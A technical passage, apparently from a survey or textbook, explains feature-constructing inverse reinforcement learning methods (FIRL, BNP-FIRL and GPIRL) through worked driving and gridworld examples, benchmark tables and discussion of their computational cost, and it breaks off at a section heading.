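If we add a distractor feature, "billboard", which is on for four of the empty stretches and one with police, the tree never tests it. Among the ten fast states, splitting on "billboard" reduces the squared differences only from 2.1 to 2.0, while splitting on "police" reduces them to zero. "Billboard" therefore has no effect on the reward. In MMPBoost, the same feature would stay in the linear part of the cost, and only the penalty on large weights would keep its weight small.

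The order of the tests depends on police being scarce. If police were on five of the ten stretches, no single test would help, and the same kind of tie can stop one of MMPBoost's trees from finding the conjunction. FIRL gives the tree more states to learn from, but a program that chooses one test at a time can still miss a pair of tests that help only when combined.

Features can also split or merge from one round to the next. Suppose the first tree could make only one split, giving the features "fast" and "not fast". In the next optimisation step, the error would still be 4.2, because no single reward for either group suits both empty and policed stretches. The next tree would split both groups on "police". FIRL grows a new tree each round instead of extending the old one, so it can also undo a split. If the new rewards no longer differ between slow cars near police and slow cars elsewhere,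 the new tree doesn't separate them, and the two features merge.

With the four features in the table, the error in the next optimisation step is zero, so it is natural to stop there. On a larger problem, the designer also has to limit the depth of the tree or the number of rounds, because a deep enough tree can give nearly every state its own leaf if the base features distinguish the states. A reward built on those leaves would fit almost any demonstration but be of little use on another road.

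### Using the reward somewhere else

Levine and colleagues say that the features can transfer the reward to any new environment where the base features are well defined. For each state of the new environment, a program follows the tree's tests to a leaf and looks up that leaf's reward. It then passes the rewards to a planner, without needing any further demonstrations.

How well a learned reward transfers in practice depends on the base features. Suppose the states are the cells of a grid and each base feature tests whether a cell lies beyond a certain row or column. Each leaf then covers a rectangle of cells. These features also exist on any other grid of the same size, but a reward for being in the top left corner is useless if the goal has moved to the bottom right. A reward based on whether police are within two car-lengths can transfer better, because that test has the same meaning on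 every road.

The dynamics of the training environment matter too. In the ten-stretch road example, the reward in the table gives +0.5 for driving slowly near police, the same as for driving fast on an empty stretch. This does no harm on the training road, where the car moves on to the next stretch at either speed. On a highway where a slow car can stay beside a patrol car, the policy could keep it there indefinitely without losing any reward.

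A different reward explains the same demonstration without this problem. It gives 0 for driving slowly anywhere, +1 for driving fast on an empty stretch and −1 for driving fast near police, so it needs only three leaves. The demonstration gives no grounds for choosing between the two rewards, but the first optimisation step selects the one in the table because its values are closer together, with squared differences of 5 instead of 9.2.

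If the training road had allowed the driver to stay beside the patrol car, the conditions on V would have forced down the reward for driving slowly near police. Those conditions require leaving the patrol car behind and speeding up, as the expert does, to have a higher value than staying beside it. A planner that models how traffic moves can therefore get more information from the same driving style. For the same reason, the designer should train on an environment in which the tempting wrong behaviours are possible.

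### The highway test

Levine and colleagues tested FIRL with two experts, "lawful" and "outlaw", on a simulated highway where speed runs from 1 to 4. The lawful expert drives fast but not in the right lane, and the outlaw slows down near police. Both policies therefore depend on conjunctions, "fast and right lane" for the lawful expert and "fast and police" for the outlaw. The simulator also supplied many distractor features.

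In a supplement to the paper, Levine and colleagues compare FIRL with linear MMP, Abbeel and Ng's method, and MMPBoost. They ran MMPBoost themselves for 8 rounds, using decision trees of depth 5. They had tried a variety of settings and found these representative.

They also gave MMPBoost a crude form of feature selection. The linear part starts with one feature, and any others have to enter through a tree. MMPBoost (S) starts with the feature for driving at speed 1. This was a generous choice because the feature is known to be relevant and the other learned policies went wrong mostly by driving at that speed. MMPBoost (L) starts with the feature for being in the middle lane. Both versions ran for 16 rounds because they started with fewer features.

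In the table, "misprediction" is how often the learned policy chooses a different action from the expert. "Distance" is the gap between the two policies' average feature totals, and smaller is better. The random policy is the baseline.

| Policy | Lawful: misprediction | Distance | Average speed | Outlaw: misprediction | Distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.375 |
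| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost (S) | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost (L) | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| Linear MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

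FIRL has the best misprediction and distance scores with both experts. With the lawful expert, its lead is much larger on distance than on misprediction. Its misprediction is only about halfway between the random policy's and a perfect score, and 1.2 points better than MMPBoost (S)'s. Its distance is roughly a ninth of the random policy's and less than a third of MMPBoost (S)'s.

A policy can differ from the expert's in many actions and still produce much the same driving. Changing lanes a moment later, for example, counts as a mistake but hardly affects how much time the car spends in each lane. Some of the differences may also occur in situations that a good driver rarely gets into. Conversely, a few wrong actions near patrol cars are enough to ruin the outlaw's policy. Misprediction is therefore a poor measure of how well a policy drives, and a one-point gap means little because the comparison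 has no error bars.

Average speed can be just as misleading. MMPBoost (S) matches the lawful expert's average speed to three decimal places, but in the videos Levine and colleagues published, it sometimes speeds in the right lane. Its outlaw counterpart frequently speeds near police cars. The starting feature stopped the car from habitually slowing to speed 1, but the car still did not learn when to slow down.

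MMPBoost (L) had similar trouble. Its lawful car drives at speed 4 in the right lane and, after some distance, slows permanently to speed 1. Its outlaw car keeps going but often passes police at speed 3 or 4. Standard MMPBoost behaves much like linear MMP but does slightly worse with the lawful expert. Adding new features by boosting therefore brought no significant improvement, although the task clearly required them.

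### Why the distractors overwhelmed boosting

Levine and colleagues give two explanations. One is that MMPBoost has no mechanism for selecting relevant features. Starting with a single feature was meant to make up for this, but it only delays the use of distractors. A full tree of depth 5 contains 31 tests, any of which can use a distractor, and the algorithm can make nearly 500 such tests over 16 rounds.

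The other explanation is that MMPBoost trains its classifiers only on the states along the demonstration and the planner's current path, while FIRL's optimisation step uses every state. Levine and colleagues offer this as an intuition and leave a proper analysis to future work, but a small example supports it.

For example, suppose an expert can choose among three routes of equal length. Route A is dry, route B is muddy and passes a billboard, and route C is muddy and has no billboard. The expert chooses A. If the planner currently prefers B, MMPBoost labels A with −1 and B with +1. "Mud" and "billboard" separate A from B equally well, so the tree may choose either.

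FIRL has to make A better than both B and C. With a margin of 1, and treating each route as a single state, the most uniform rewards are 2/3 for A and −1/3 for B and C. The squared differences add up to 0.67. Splitting on "billboard" reduces them only to 0.5, because C has no billboard but still needs a low reward. Splitting on "mud" reduces them to zero, so the tree splits on "mud".

MMPBoost can recover from the wrong choice. Once it penalizes billboards, the planner will switch to C, and the next tree can find the mud. Refitting the weights may even remove the penalty on billboards. But correcting the mistake takes another round, whereas FIRL avoided it at the start. With many distractors and many wrong routes to rule out, eight or sixteen rounds may be far too few.

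FIRL uses more states but has no extra information about the expert. The extra states help because the algorithm can use where each action leads to work out which alternatives the expert passed up. Without route C, "mud" and "billboard" would tie for FIRL as well. Adding states with no bearing on the expert's choices would not help, because if nothing raises or lowers a state's reward, the optimisation step gives it the average of its group.

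The comparison also doesn't fully test boosting. Levine and colleagues report trying several settings for MMPBoost, but none of its developers took part. Their trees could have up to 32 leaves, compared with the eight or ten that Ratliff and colleagues used. Larger trees can fit more coincidences, particularly when they learn from only a few paths.

LEARCH was not in the comparison either, although Ratliff and colleagues had published it the year before. Its main practical advantage is that it keeps costs positive for A*, which would not help on a highway where the car just keeps driving. Its phased version, which adds an occasional tree to a mostly linear function, might have overfitted less than MMPBoost. But it still trains each tree only on the demonstrated and planned paths, so the reasoning about the three routes applies to it too.

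### Rewards that a single tree expresses badly

A tree is good at representing exceptions but bad at representing sums. Suppose a driver has eight independent yes-or-no preferences, such as staying out of the left lane and keeping away from motorcycles, and the reward adds them up. A linear reward needs only eight weights. In FIRL, only one constructed feature is on in each state, so the tree needs a separate leaf for every combination with a different total, which can mean 2⁸ = 256 leaves if the preferences all have different strengths. The demonstrations would have to provide evidence about each leaf separately, because learning that motorcycles are bad in the left lane does not change the reward for motorcycles in the right lane.

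Gradual effects cause a similar difficulty. FIRL's base features are discrete, so a designer who wants to include the distance to the next car must first divide it into ranges. If the reward rises steadily with distance over ten ranges, an accurate tree needs ten leaves, while a linear reward needs one weight. The algorithm also cannot correct the designer's choice of ranges. If the driver slows down within two car-lengths of the police but the designer only tests for five car-lengths, no conjunction can recover the true boundary.

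*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which uses neural networks for the reward, describes conjunction-based methods as reaching only "a limited set of nonlinear rewards". This is fair in practice. In principle, a sufficiently deep tree can express any reward that depends on a list of yes-or-no features, since it can test all of them on every branch. But 20 such features have more than a million combinations, which is too many to demonstrate. FIRL works well when a short list of exceptions describes the reward, as on the highway.

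### The price of considering every state

The quadratic program needs the probability of every outcome of every action in every state. A highway simulator defines these probabilities, but for a real road the designer would have to model how other drivers respond, and errors in that model would show up as false preferences in the reward.

FIRL is also hard to apply to large maps. Crusher's 60 km² of satellite imagery contained about 167 million cells. FIRL would need a reward and a value for each, which means solving a single optimization problem with over 300 million unknowns and roughly eight inequalities per cell. LEARCH only has to run a route planner, which can ignore most of the map. Considering only two paths at a time is a weakness when there are many distractors, but it makes LEARCH practical on maps of this size.

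### When the expert makes a mistake

FIRL treats every demonstrated action as optimal. On the ten-stretch road, suppose the driver fails to notice one of the three patrol cars and speeds past it. The optimisation step must then make speeding the better choice on that stretch, which gives the three states in "fast and police" rewards of −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. If that stretch has a billboard and the other two with police do not, the tree can separate it from them by constructing the feature "fast and police and billboard" and giving it a reward of +0.5. FIRL has then encoded the driver's mistake as a preference for speeding past police where there is a billboard.

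If the base features cannot distinguish that stretch from the other two, the tree cannot fit the mistake. That is better for transfer, but the error in the optimisation step never reaches zero, so the algorithm needs another stopping criterion. Two demonstrations that take different actions in the same state cause a harder conflict. Each action would have to be better than the other by a margin, so no reward would satisfy the conditions unless the designer relaxed them.

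More demonstrations don't necessarily help, because each new one may contain a mistake, and the program can't discount a mistake even when most of the other demonstrations contradict it. The following year, Levine and colleagues introduced a method based on Gaussian processes that balances the simplicity of the reward against its consistency with the observed actions, so an occasional mistake doesn't necessarily change the reward.

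If the first test in the tree uses a distractor, the distractor becomes part of every constructed feature, because every leaf includes the answer to that test. FIRL also returns only one tree and doesn't indicate whether another set of conjunctions would have explained the demonstrations almost as well. Choi and Kim kept the conjunctions in BNP-FIRL but replaced the single set of features with a probability distribution over many possible sets.

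## BNP-FIRL: a probability distribution over conjunctions

In 2013 Choi and Kim published BNP-FIRL, short for Bayesian nonparametric feature construction for inverse reinforcement learning. It assigns a probability to every possible set of conjunctions and draws sets at random, so well-supported sets appear more often. "Bayesian" means the probabilities combine a prior (the designer's initial expectations) with evidence from the demonstrations. "Nonparametric" here means the designer doesn't fix the number of conjunctions in advance.

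The reward is a weighted sum of K constructed features, each 1 or 0:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_K φ_K(s).

In FIRL exactly one constructed feature is on in each state. In BNP-FIRL any number can be on at once.

### Three sets of switches

Given M yes-or-no base features, three sets of switches specify the conjunctions:

- x is a list of M switches. If x_m is 0, no conjunction uses base feature m.
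- Z is a table with M rows and K columns. If Z_mk is 1, base feature m belongs to conjunction k.
- U is a table of the same shape. If U_mk is 1, the base feature enters conjunction k as it stands, and if it is 0, the conjunction uses its negation.

A base feature affects a conjunction only if both x and Z allow it. For the driver who slows down for the police, the switches might be as follows.

| Base feature | x | Z, first conjunction | Z, second conjunction | U, second conjunction |
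|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Police | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Billboard | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

U is also 1 for "fast" in the first conjunction, so the two constructed features are "fast" and "fast and not police". Z includes "billboard" in the second conjunction, but x turns "billboard" off. With weights of −1 and +2, the reward is +1 for driving fast with no police nearby, −1 for driving fast near police and 0 for driving slowly.

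### The Indian buffet process

The prior on Z must allow any number of columns, so Choi and Kim use the Indian buffet process. *The Indian Buffet Process* (Griffiths and Ghahramani, 2011) explains it with customers who walk in turn past a buffet of infinitely many dishes. Here the customers are base features and the dishes are conjunctions. The first base feature joins a random number of conjunctions, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean α. The i-th base feature joins each existing conjunction with probability m/i, where m is the number of earlier base features in it. It then joins a random number of new conjunctions, α/i on average.

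Conjunctions with more members are therefore more likely to gain others, and new conjunctions become rarer. The order of the base features does not affect the probabilities, apart from how the columns are numbered. Griffiths and Ghahramani show that each base feature joins α conjunctions on average, and the average number of conjunctions is α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M).

With α = 1 and the 31 base features of Choi and Kim's highway test, the prior gives on average about four conjunctions with 31 members in total. That is nearly eight each, which is a lot for a readable rule. Changing α doesn't change this length, because it scales the average number of conjunctions and the average total membership by the same factor. The list x shortens the conjunctions. If it leaves a quarter of the base features on, about two conditions remain in each. Choi and Kim compare this part of the prior to a sparse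 version of the buffet process that Rai and Daumé developed in *The Infinite Hierarchical Factor Regression Model* and applied to gene-expression data.

Each switch in x is on with the same unknown probability, which has a prior with two parameters, β₁ and β₂. The designer chooses these parameters so that most base features are likely to be off. Each switch in U is on with probability one half.

The process sets no upper limit on the number of columns, but only 3^M different conjunctions exist (about 600 trillion for the highway), since each of the M base features can be present, negated or absent.

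### How mistakes count

To measure how well a reward explains the demonstrations, Choi and Kim use a formula from Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let Q\*(s,a) be the total discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The probability of the demonstrations D is

P(D | R) = ∏ exp(η Q\*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(η Q\*(s,b)),

where the product runs over the demonstrated state-action pairs and the sum over the available actions b. This is called a softmax. Good actions are likely and bad ones are unlikely but never impossible. The setting η expresses how reliably the expert picks the best action.

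Suppose the driver mistakenly speeds past one patrol car, beside a billboard. Under the reward above, the correct speed is worth 1 more than the wrong one on every stretch, so with η = 2 the driver chooses correctly with probability 0.88. Adding an exception that makes speeding the correct choice at that billboard would raise the probability of the mistaken action from 0.12 to 0.88, a factor of 7.4. The prior may or may not outweigh this increase. If the driver slows down there in a second demonstration, the exception makes that action less likely by the same factor, so the two demonstrations cancel out. If the driver also slows down in a third, the demonstrations are less probable with the exception than without it. Under FIRL's strict conditions, the second demonstration would have left no solution.

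Ramachandran and Amir mostly put independent priors on the rewards of separate states. Choi and Kim used the same likelihood but put the prior on conjunctions and weights, so the reward can be used on another map.

### One sweep of the sampler

There are too many possible rewards to list, so the algorithm samples them using Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts from some setting of the switches and weights and changes them one at a time so that, in the long run, it visits each reward in proportion to its probability. One sweep goes as follows.

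1. For each base feature, redraw its switch in x.
2. For each base feature and each conjunction, redraw the negation switch in U.
3. For each base feature, redraw its membership in Z of every conjunction that has another member. Then propose a few new conjunctions with this base feature as their only member, and accept or reject them together.
4. For each conjunction, propose a weight near the current one, and accept or reject it.

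To redraw a switch, the algorithm multiplies the prior for each of its two positions by the probability of the demonstrations under that position, then picks a position at random in proportion to the products. Suppose a highway conjunction contains only "fast", and the algorithm is redrawing the switch for "police". One base feature out of 31 is already a member, so the prior odds are 30 to 1 against adding "police". It has an even chance of being added if it makes the demonstrations 30 times as likely. Over 200 recorded steps, that requires the probability of each step to rise by an average of less than 2 per cent.

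The sampler always accepts the proposals in steps 3 and 4 if they raise the relevant probability and sometimes accepts them if they lower it. This lets it get past the ties that can stop a tree-growing program. For example, it can keep "fast" with a small weight that does little good, add "police" in a later sweep, and then find a weight that helps, though how long this takes depends on chance.

After many sweeps, Choi and Kim average the sampled rewards state by state and plan with the average. Ramachandran and Amir had proved that this maximizes expected value. A fixed policy's value is a weighted sum of the state rewards, so its average value over all the samples equals its value under the average reward. Choi and Kim show the learned features from the single most probable sample, because the average is not a short list of conjunctions. An extension in *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement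 Learning* (2016) instead feeds the features and weights from several iterations to a neural network, which supplies the state values.

### Objectworld

Objectworld is an N × N grid with coloured objects scattered at random. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and 30 per cent of the time it moves in a random direction instead. Levine and colleagues introduced objectworld for their Gaussian process method. In their version, each object has an inner and an outer colour, and the inner colours are all distractors. Choi and Kim's adaptation gives each object a single colour.

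Their base features have the form "the nearest object of colour i is less than j cells away", for every colour and every whole number j up to N. On a 32 × 32 grid with four colours, that makes 128 base features. The true reward depends on two of them:

- +1 if colour 1 is less than 3 cells away and colour 2 is less than 2 cells away;
- −2 if colour 1 is less than 3 cells away but colour 2 is not less than 2 cells away;
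- 0 everywhere else.

BNP-FIRL found four features.

| Learned feature | Weight | In the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| Colour 1 < 3 and colour 2 < 2 | 8.61 | +1 |
| Colour 1 < 3 and not colour 2 < 2 | −11.53 | −2 |
| Colour 1 < 3 and not colour 2 < 2 and colour 3 < 9 | −7.29 | No such term |
| Not colour 3 < 9 | 0.51 | No such term |

The first two are the conditions in the true rule, with the same thresholds. The other two involve a distractor. Several features can be on at once, so their weights have to be added to find their combined effect.

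| Where the agent is | True reward | Learned, colour 3 < 9 | Learned, colour 3 farther away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near colours 1 and 2 | 1 | 8.61 | 9.12 |
| Near colour 1 only | −2 | −18.82 | −11.02 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so the ratios between rewards matter more than their sizes. Where colour 3 is less than 9 cells away, the penalty is 2.2 times the bonus, close to the true ratio of 2. Farther away, it is 1.2 times the bonus, so the learned reward penalises the bad cells too little relative to the bonus. A transfer environment with few objects of colour 3 would expose this error more than the training grid did.

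FIRL produced 21 features on the same task. Choi and Kim attribute its weaker results mainly to the limit of one constructed feature per state. This can't be the whole explanation, because the true rule divides the grid into just three regions, which a tree with three leaves can represent exactly. The other 18 leaves must have come from how FIRL chose its rewards and grew its tree. BNP-FIRL's prior against long lists probably explains some of its advantage over FIRL.

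Researchers still use objectworld, but placing objects at random can leave out colours that an experiment needs. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, used a 10 × 10 version to separate demonstrations by experts with different preferences. Their default grid contained no blue objects, although one expert was supposed to like blue. Of 20 further random layouts, only one contained all three colours that the experts cared about. Choi and Kim used a larger grid and averaged over ten layouts, which makes this problem less of a concern.

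### Overlapping features and tree leaves

Overlap matters more when a reward has several unrelated exceptions. Suppose there are three, each a conjunction of two base features that the others don't use: speeding near police, tailgating a motorcycle, and changing lanes on a bend. BNP-FIRL needs three features and three weights. A tree needs three leaves to test for the first exception (no police; police but not fast; police and fast). It then has to test for the second under each of those three leaves, and for the third under each of the resulting nine. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 leaves, assuming that every combination of exceptions gives a different total reward. A fourth exception would increase the number to 81.

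Overlapping conjunctions can also express "or", which a single conjunction of these base features often can't. In Choi and Kim's highway test, police cars and police motorcycles have separate base features, but the expert slows down for either. A penalty of −3 on "fast" and a bonus of +3 on "fast and no police car and no police motorcycle" cancel when neither vehicle is near, but the penalty remains if either is.

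### Noisy demonstrations and the highway

Choi and Kim scored each method by its expected value difference, which is how much true reward the agent loses, averaged over all starting states, by following the policy that is best under the learned reward. They measured it on ten training grids and ten transfer environments per grid, varying the number of colours and demonstrations, and reported the scores as graphs.

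With optimal demonstrations, BNP-FIRL did better than FIRL and about as well as the Gaussian process method. When the expert acted at random a fifth of the time, BNP-FIRL did better than both. FIRL's weakness with noisy demonstrations was expected, since Levine and colleagues had already found that it learned an overly complex reward on objectworld from a suboptimal expert.

The lead over the Gaussian process method is harder to explain, because that method also models the expert's choices as random. Choi and Kim conjecture that their likelihood is particularly robust to noise. But it does not describe well an expert who sometimes picks an action at random. Such an expert makes serious and minor mistakes equally often, whereas under the softmax serious mistakes are much rarer. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the expert does not explore at random in this way. The better result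 may be due as much to the short list of features, which makes it harder to fit the expert's random actions.

On the simulated highway, Choi and Kim used 200 steps of optimal driving by an expert who slows down near police. BNP-FIRL again did better than FIRL but slightly worse than the Gaussian process method. BNP-FIRL and the Gaussian process method both learned rewards that looked very similar to the true one.

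### Taxi drivers in San Francisco

For the last test, Choi and Kim took 500 real trips by 10 San Francisco taxis from a public collection of GPS traces and matched them to a road network of 20,531 segments. The trips covered 1,137 miles in all, an average of 2.27 miles each. Each segment is a state, and each action takes the driver onto a connecting segment. All rewards are negative except at the destination, where the reward is zero and the trip ends.

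Each trip has its own destination and so its own decision problem, but all trips share one set of features and weights. The base features describe the road type, speed limit, number of lanes, and turn angle, and whether the road is one-way.

The table gives averages from five-fold cross-validation. The researchers train on four fifths of the trips and test on the rest, and do this five times with a different fifth held out each time. Turn accuracy is the share of correct choices at intersections. Route accuracy is the share of distance on the correct segments. Standard errors are in brackets.

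| Method | Turns (%) | Route (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.06 (0.14) | 32.91 (0.21) |
| Weights set by counting how often drivers used each feature | 83.79 (0.21) | 43.42 (0.23) |
| Maximum entropy, linear | 80.27 (0.67) | 42.80 (1.07) |
| Bayesian, linear | 84.97 (0.58) | 46.87 (0.92) |
| BNP-FIRL, most probable sample | 86.22 (0.24) | 48.42 (0.54) |
| BNP-FIRL, average reward | 86.28 (0.18) | 48.70 (0.70) |

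The fairest comparison is with Choi and Kim's earlier linear Bayesian method, which received all the base features but could not combine them. Conjunctions added 1.3 points on turns and 1.8 on routes, each roughly twice the linear method's standard error. Most of the improvement over the shortest path came from having sensible base features. Even the counting heuristic gained more than six points on turns. Choi and Kim left out FIRL and the Gaussian process method because they found both hard to adapt to many decision problems with a shared reward.

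The learned features show why conjunctions added so little.

| Weight | Feature |
|---|---|
| −2.40 | Hard left turn |
| −1.98 | Highway, and not a secondary street, not below 20 mph, not a soft right turn, not straight on |
| −1.38 | Limit above 40 mph |
| −0.41 | Not a highway and not one-way |
| −0.27 | Highway |
| −0.24 | Not straight on |
| −0.21 | Not below 20 mph, not two lanes, not one-way |
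| −0.12 | Limit of 20–30 mph |
| −0.11 | Primary street |

Six of the nine features contain a single condition, so this reward is mostly linear. The second feature combines several conditions. It penalises turning on a highway but exempts soft right turns, which Choi and Kim read as exit ramps. On a one-way highway with a limit above 40 mph, the penalty is 1.65 for going straight on, 1.89 for a soft right and 6.27 for a hard left. A linear reward could lower the penalty for soft rights on all roads, but not on highways alone. The same feature also contains a redundant condition, since a highway is never a secondary street. The prior makes redundant conditions less likely but doesn't rule them out.

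Choi and Kim explain the drivers' apparent dislike of highways by the shortness of the trips. But the base features don't include a segment's length, so a mile of highway between exits counts once, just like a city block. This makes a highway route look attractive because it has few segments, and the algorithm may have penalized fast roads heavily to offset that. If so, part of the apparent dislike comes from the missing length feature, and the weights would transfer poorly to a map that divides its roads into segments differently.

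### What the designer supplies

BNP-FIRL chooses the number of features, the conditions in each feature and whether each condition is negated. The designer no longer has to limit the depth of a tree, but still has to supply every relevant measurement as a set of yes-or-no conditions. Choi and Kim make the method less sensitive to the choice of thresholds by offering every whole-number distance on objectworld and six distances per type of vehicle on the highway. In both tests, these distances included the thresholds in the true rule.

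*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making* (2017) describes the use of an Indian buffet process in inverse reinforcement learning as feature selection rather than feature learning, on the grounds that the features are already known. This is true of the measurements supplied to BNP-FIRL, but it understates the method, which builds conjunctions such as "fast and not police" from those measurements.

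The designer also sets α, β₁, β₂, η, a prior for the weights and the size of the proposed weight changes. Choi and Kim call the prior an advantage because it can include knowledge of the task, but they don't report the values they used or how sensitive the results are to them. Katupilla and Lakshminath's experiments with a related sampler, with a similar setting for the number of groups, give some reason for caution. After 300 sweeps, the sampler found three groups of demonstrations at low settings and four at high ones, although there were only two. It found the correct two after 500 sweeps, but a designer who stopped at 300 would have had no obvious sign that the result was wrong.

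Finally, the designer supplies the dynamics, as in FIRL.

### Planning for every proposed change

Computing the likelihood requires Q\*, which means solving the decision problem, so the sampler has to plan again for each proposed change that alters the reward. With M base features and K conjunctions, one sweep includes M proposed changes to x, up to MK each to U and Z, and K to the weights, plus a few new conjunctions. For objectworld with 128 base features and four conjunctions, that comes to about 1,150 planning problems per sweep.

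If x has turned a base feature off, changing that feature's entries in U and Z doesn't affect the reward, so a program can skip the planning for those changes. With five base features on, at most 172 of the 1,150 changes can alter the reward. The prior that keeps conjunctions short therefore also saves a good deal of computation.

The taxi data require more computation because each reward needs a separate plan for every destination. With 18 base features, nine conjunctions and 400 training trips, a sweep could require up to 140,000 plans. Choi and Kim give no running times.

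Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, reduces computation by keeping the current best policy. It replans only if the proposed reward makes some other action better, and it starts from the old policy. PolicyWalk still scales badly. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) measured how many seconds each effectively independent sample took on small grids with a separate reward for each state.

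| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with better proposals | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The better proposals use the gradient of the probability to make long jumps that are still likely to be accepted. ValueWalk uses them too, and also avoids planning altogether. It proposes values of Q\* and works backwards to the reward:

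R(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max_b Q\*(s′,b).

This takes one step, whereas going from R to Q\* means solving the whole problem.

Neither improvement carries over easily to BNP-FIRL. A switch is either on or off, so it has no gradient to follow. And if the sampler proposed arbitrary values of Q\*, the resulting rewards would almost never be a weighted sum of a few conjunctions. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) also works with Q\* but fits an approximate distribution instead of sampling, which is fast enough to learn from the raw screen images of Atari games. It gives a mean and an uncertainty for the reward of each state-action pair, but no list of conditions that a person could check.

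## Gaussian process and neural network rewards on the same features

FIRL and BNP-FIRL combine base features by writing out conjunctions. Gaussian process inverse reinforcement learning (GPIRL), which Levine and colleagues introduced in 2011, combines base features without constructing any new ones. It gives similar rewards to states with similar base features, and learns how much each feature counts towards similarity.

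### Similar states, similar rewards

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution, which in GPIRL has a mean of zero before any evidence comes in. A formula called a kernel gives the covariance between each pair of values. For two states with base feature values x and x′, GPIRL's basic kernel is

k(x, x′) = β exp( −½ Σ λₘ (xₘ − x′ₘ)² ),

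where the sum runs over the base features. β sets the overall size of the rewards, and λₘ is the relevance weight of feature m. If λₘ is zero, feature m has no effect on the reward. If it is large, states that differ in feature m can have very different rewards.

Suppose β is 1 and the relevance weights for the driver who slows down near police are 4 for "fast", 4 for "police" and 0 for "billboard". Two states that differ only in "billboard" have a correlation of 1, so they must have the same reward. Two states that differ only in "police" have a correlation of e^(−2), or about 0.14, so their rewards are almost independent. The reward can therefore be +1 for driving fast on an empty road, −1 for driving fast near police and 0 for driving slowly in either place, which no weighted sum of "fast" and "police" can produce.

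The relevance weights also determine the reward that the process predicts for combinations of features it has no evidence about. Suppose driving slowly has a reward of 0, with or without police nearby, and driving fast on an empty road has a reward of +1, but nothing is known about driving fast near police. Large weights, such as 4, make the process treat each combination of features separately, so it predicts a reward of 0.14 there, close to its starting mean of zero. Small weights, such as 0.1, make the reward almost additive, so it predicts 0.95, nearly the same as a weighted sum would.

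### How irrelevant features lose their weight

GPIRL searches for the rewards u at a chosen set of points, together with the kernel settings, that maximise

log P(D | r) − ½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K| + log P(settings).

Here D is the set of demonstrations, r is the resulting reward for every state, and K is the table of kernel values between the chosen points. The first term measures how well the reward explains the demonstrations. The second penalises different rewards at points that the kernel treats as similar, and the third favours kernels that treat many points as similar.

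The second and third terms can push a feature's weight in opposite directions. If two points differ only in "billboard", lowering that feature's weight from 4 to 0.01 raises the total by about 2.7 when both points have a reward of +1, which makes this explanation nearly 15 times as probable. When one has +1 and the other −1, the same change lowers the total by almost 200. The weight on "billboard" therefore shrinks unless explaining the demonstrations requires different rewards with and without a billboard. Levine and colleagues also add a penalty of log(λₘ + 1) for each feature, which favours explanations with few relevant features.

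Because of the third term, the total rises without limit if all the relevance weights and rewards shrink towards zero together, since K then approaches a table of identical rows. In ordinary Gaussian process regression, the measured outputs prevent this, but GPIRL has no measured rewards to fit. Levine and colleagues prevent it by treating the positions of the points as slightly uncertain and penalising settings under which one point's reward almost exactly determines another's.

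### A model of imperfect experts

To allow for mistakes, GPIRL uses the maximum entropy model of behaviour, in which the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Writing Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a in state s, the model gives

P(a | s) = exp( Q(s,a) − V(s) ), where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,b)

and the sum runs over the available actions b.

BNP-FIRL's likelihood is similar, but it values each action as if the expert will act perfectly afterwards, whereas GPIRL's V(s) allows for later mistakes. The probability changes smoothly with the rewards, so GPIRL can follow its gradient rather than propose random changes as BNP-FIRL does. The objective isn't convex, though, and Levine and colleagues had to restart the search from several random settings to find good solutions consistently.

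### Inducing points and learned thresholds

The chosen points are called inducing points. Once GPIRL has their rewards, the reward of any other state follows from the kernel:

r = Kᵣᵤ K⁻¹ u,

where Kᵣᵤ holds the kernel values between that state and each inducing point. The same formula gives rewards for a new environment.

Using every state as an inducing point would be slow, because the time needed to invert K grows with the cube of the number of points. A 32 × 32 grid has 1,024 states, and inverting K for 100 points takes about a thousandth of the time needed for all of them. In principle, a reward with two constant regions needs only two well-placed points. Levine and colleagues used all the states in the demonstrations, plus some random ones.

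The basic kernel favours smooth rewards, which suits a gradual preference better than a rule with a sharp boundary. For distances and other continuous features, Levine and colleagues first pass each value through an S-shaped curve,

w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/ℓ)),

and learn its centre m and width ℓ along with everything else. With m = 3 and ℓ = 0.2, distances of 2 and 4 become 0.01 and 0.99, while 4 and 10 both end up near 1. The kernel can then separate near from far without distinguishing between degrees of far. FIRL's designer has to choose such thresholds in advance, whereas GPIRL can find one per feature from the demonstrations.

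### Objectworld and human driving

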